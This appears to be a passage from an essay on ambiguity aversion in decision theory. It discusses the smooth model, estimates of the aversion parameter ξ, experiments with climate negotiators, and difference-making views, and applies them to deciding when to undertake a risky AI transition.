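For a given average chance of winning, the spread of $P$ does not affect the variance of a win-or-lose bet. If the chance is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability, the variance is 0.16 within each case plus 0.09 between the cases, which totals 0.25, the same as for a known chance of 0.5. Whelan points out that doubt about the average does raise the variance of most continuous quantities, and people may wrongly apply that intuition to win-or-lose bets.

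The intuition that ambiguity adds risk is also correct for repeated bets. Over 100 draws from one urn, the standard deviation of the number of wins is 5 if the chance of winning is known to be 0.5, and about 30 if the chance is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8 throughout. Climate damage varies by degree, so ambiguity about it usually adds risk. But humanity either survives a single AI transition or doesn't, so Whelan's result applies there. The result doesn't refute someone who understands the algebra and still prefers known odds, but it removes one common reason for that preference.

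### Epstein's objection to the smooth model

Larry Epstein, who has built models of ambiguity aversion, objected in 2010 to how the smooth model represents it. The model's original axioms assume that people use expected utility to evaluate bets on which probability distribution is correct. But if people dislike betting on the color of a ball drawn from an urn because they don't know the mix of colors, they should also dislike betting on the mix. Epstein concluded that the model may fail to separate the amount of ambiguity from a person's attitude to it. If so, economists can't safely measure φ in one setting and use it in another.

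Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji replied in 2012 that his examples pose no difficulty. If people can bet on the mix, it becomes one of the outcomes the models must describe, and the smooth rule can then produce aversion to those bets too. They defended both the separation and the possibility of measuring φ.

The reply seems to answer the logical objection, but applying the model still requires a judgement about what counts as a "model". Suppose the chance of a successful transition is either 90% or 50%. One group of experts puts a 75% probability on the higher rate, another puts 25% on it, and the planner trusts both groups equally. If she applies a logarithmic φ to the two success rates, ambiguity lowers the value of going ahead from 0.700 to 0.671. If she applies it to the groups' overall estimates of 80% and 60%, the value falls only to 0.693. The first loss is about four times the second,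 although the facts and ξ are the same.

### Where the values of ξ come from

Gollier and Gierlinger based their range of 5 to 10 on experimental results Colin Camerer reported in 1999. Millner and colleagues argue that ξ can reasonably be larger than the coefficient of risk aversion because φ applies to utility, which has different units from consumption and covers a different range. For the same reason, a value of ξ from one setting is hard to use in another.

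Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, measured ambiguity aversion by finding the known chance that people consider as good as an unknown one. Suppose someone thinks every possible mix in an urn is equally likely, and considers a bet on that urn as good as a known 45% chance of the same prize. The implied ξ depends on how much higher the person's utility would be after winning than after losing.

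| Position of someone who loses the bet | Implied ξ |
|---|---|
| Has a utility of zero | 0.5 |
| Would have had a fifth more utility by winning | 6.6 |
| Would have had a thousandth more utility by winning | about 1,200 |

In the timing model, extinction has a utility of zero, so the top row applies. A ξ of 10 would be extreme on that scale. With a ξ of 2 or more, the person would consider the bet on the unknown urn worthless.

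The effect on the transition date is then small. If today's risk is 10% or 50%, safety work removes 10% of it a year, and the background hazard is 1%, a planner with the attitude in the top row waits about two months longer than an ambiguity-neutral one. With a background hazard of 2.5%, she waits about six months longer. At ξ = 10, the extra waits are 2.7 and 4.1 years, respectively.

Jensen and Traeger's ξ of 80 is best read as a stress test. Since the carbon price barely changes even at 80, a climate planner who accepts their model doesn't need to know the correct value of ξ. An AI planner can't ignore the value in a close case, where a ξ of 0.4 or 0.6 was enough to reverse the choice.

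Some laboratory choices also don't fit the theory. In *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox* (2023), an experiment with 708 Americans, 55% preferred a bet with known odds to an ambiguous bet that always had a better chance of winning. Neither a smooth nor a maxmin planner would do this, because the ambiguous bet is better under every model. A ξ fitted to such choices would partly measure something other than ambiguity aversion as the theory defines it.

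### An experiment with climate policymakers

Most of this evidence comes from students, so Berger and Bosetti interviewed 80 people from 49 countries at the UN climate conference in Paris in December 2015. Of these, 43 were negotiators, and most of the others represented campaign groups or research institutions. Participants chose a color and an urn, and a correct guess was worth €50, though only one person in 50 played for real money. The experiment compared an urn of 50 red and 50 black balls with each of three alternatives.

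| Alternative urn | Preferred the 50–50 urn | Indifferent | Preferred the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| All red or all black, depending on a coin toss | 30% | 51% | 19% |
| All red according to one expert, all black according to another | 51% | 29% | 20% |
| 100 balls in an unknown mix | 57.5% | 27.5% | 15% |

A majority were therefore ambiguity-averse, as were 70% of the 189 students in a follow-up experiment. Berger and Bosetti asked whether the policymakers had failed to combine probabilities. Of the 58 who were not indifferent to the unknown mix, 24 were indifferent to the coin toss, so they apparently saw that it also gave a 50% chance. Berger and Bosetti conclude that the aversion need not be irrational, and that this strengthens the case for using ambiguity models to guide policy.

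The evidence about the negotiators is weaker than this summary suggests. Only 7 of the 30 negotiators who were not indifferent to the unknown mix were indifferent to the coin toss, compared with 17 of the 28 other participants. Trouble with probabilities could therefore explain many of the negotiators' choices. A preference also isn't reasonable just because the person holding it got the arithmetic right. Participants could have chosen their color by tossing a coin, which gives a 50% chance of winning with any mix, as Howard Raiffa pointed out in reply to Ellsberg in 1961.

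The experiment measured the direction of people's attitudes but not their strength, so it gives no value for ξ.

### From small bets to survival

Someone who loses a €50 bet can carry on much as before and bet again another day, but neither is possible after extinction. People's choices about small bets therefore can't show how they would treat unknown odds when survival is at stake. A person might reasonably be more cautious then, or might decide that only the overall chance of survival matters and become ambiguity-neutral.

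A democratic argument for using the public's attitudes anyway is that the public would bear the risk, and an official who ignores their dislike of unknown odds substitutes her own attitude for theirs. But people's attitudes change with the setting. In *The Effect of Ambiguity in Strategic Environments*, Cabrales, Brañas and colleagues had 1,500 people in Spain play a game in which a group succeeds only if its members contribute enough in total. A maxmin model predicted larger contributions under ambiguity, but on average ambiguity made no difference.

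A planner has good reason to respect what people value, such as longer lives or the survival of their grandchildren. She has less reason to copy their mistakes about probability, and the experiments don't separate values from mistakes well enough to establish a ξ for public policy. People may also object to anyone gambling with their lives on odds that nobody can justify. That objection is about consent and who should decide, and making φ more concave doesn't address it.

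A more useful approach is to start with the neutral date and ask how large ξ must be to change the decision. If a ξ of 0.4 is enough, the planner should treat the choice as close, but if it takes 50, the dispute over ambiguity aversion hardly matters.

### Ambiguity about the world or about one's own effect

A planner who dislikes ambiguity must also decide what she wants to be less ambiguous. She may care about how the world turns out, as the climate models assume, or about how much difference her own act makes compared with doing nothing. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) show in *On the desire to make a difference* that these two attitudes can lead to opposite choices.

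Suppose a planner can make the AI transition now, with a 25% risk of failure, or wait a decade and reduce the risk to 10%. The chance of losing everything during the wait is 2% under one model and 34% under the other. Going now therefore has a 75% chance of success under both models, while waiting has an 88.2% chance under the first and a 59.4% chance under the second. The cautious planner in the table uses a simple rule that Greaves and colleagues also use. For each option, she puts 60% of the weight on the model in which it does worse and 40% on the other.

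| What the planner evaluates | Go now | Wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, neutral | 0.750 | 0.738 | Go now |
| Chance of success, cautious | 0.750 | 0.709 | Go now |
| Difference made, cautious, with waiting as "doing nothing" | −0.017 | 0 | Wait |
| Difference made, cautious, with going as "doing nothing" | 0 | −0.041 | Go now |

The planner in the third row waits because, compared with waiting, going now could make things worse by 0.132 or better by 0.156, while waiting makes a difference of zero by definition. Waiting is also dangerous, since her chance of success if she waits ranges from 59% to 88%, but she counts this ambiguity against going now. The last row changes only the definition of doing nothing and keeps the same facts and degree of caution.

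For AI, that definition is disputable. If developers will launch unless a government stops them, launching is the default and a pause is the intervention. *Better difference-making views* criticizes aversion to risk in one's own effect because it privileges a default option, and notes that some of the paper's arguments also apply to ambiguity. Greaves and colleagues accept the idea of doing nothing only for the sake of argument.

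The same confusion is possible in climate policy, but it's easier to notice. In the earlier example with two climate models, a maxmin planner who cares about the outcome cuts emissions by 66.7%. If she cared only about the worst difference her cuts could make, she wouldn't cut at all, because abatement has a cost and no benefit if the climate is insensitive. Few people would call leaving emissions uncut the cautious choice. But waiting to build superintelligence looks both passive and cautious, so a planner can easily mistake a dislike of causing harm for a concern about survival.

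Greaves and colleagues also show that this attitude can be self-defeating when several people act on it. Suppose two people each bet on a draw from an urn to save lives, one on black and the other on red. Each can choose an urn with a known 50–50 mix, where a win saves 10 lives, or an urn with an unknown mix, where a win saves the equivalent of 10.5. One ball is drawn from each urn, so if both people choose the same urn, exactly one of them wins. If both choose the unknown urn, they are therefore certain to save the equivalent of 10.5 lives. But if each thinks the chance of winning with that urn is between 40% and 60%, and puts a weight of more than 62% on the worse end, both choose the known urn and save only 10.

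They claim only that caring about one's own difference isn't pure concern for making the world better, not that it is always wrong. A planner might believe that causing deaths by launching is worse than letting people die during a delay. This belief would give her a reason to wait even if she knew every probability exactly, so it belongs in her account of what counts as harm, not in ξ.
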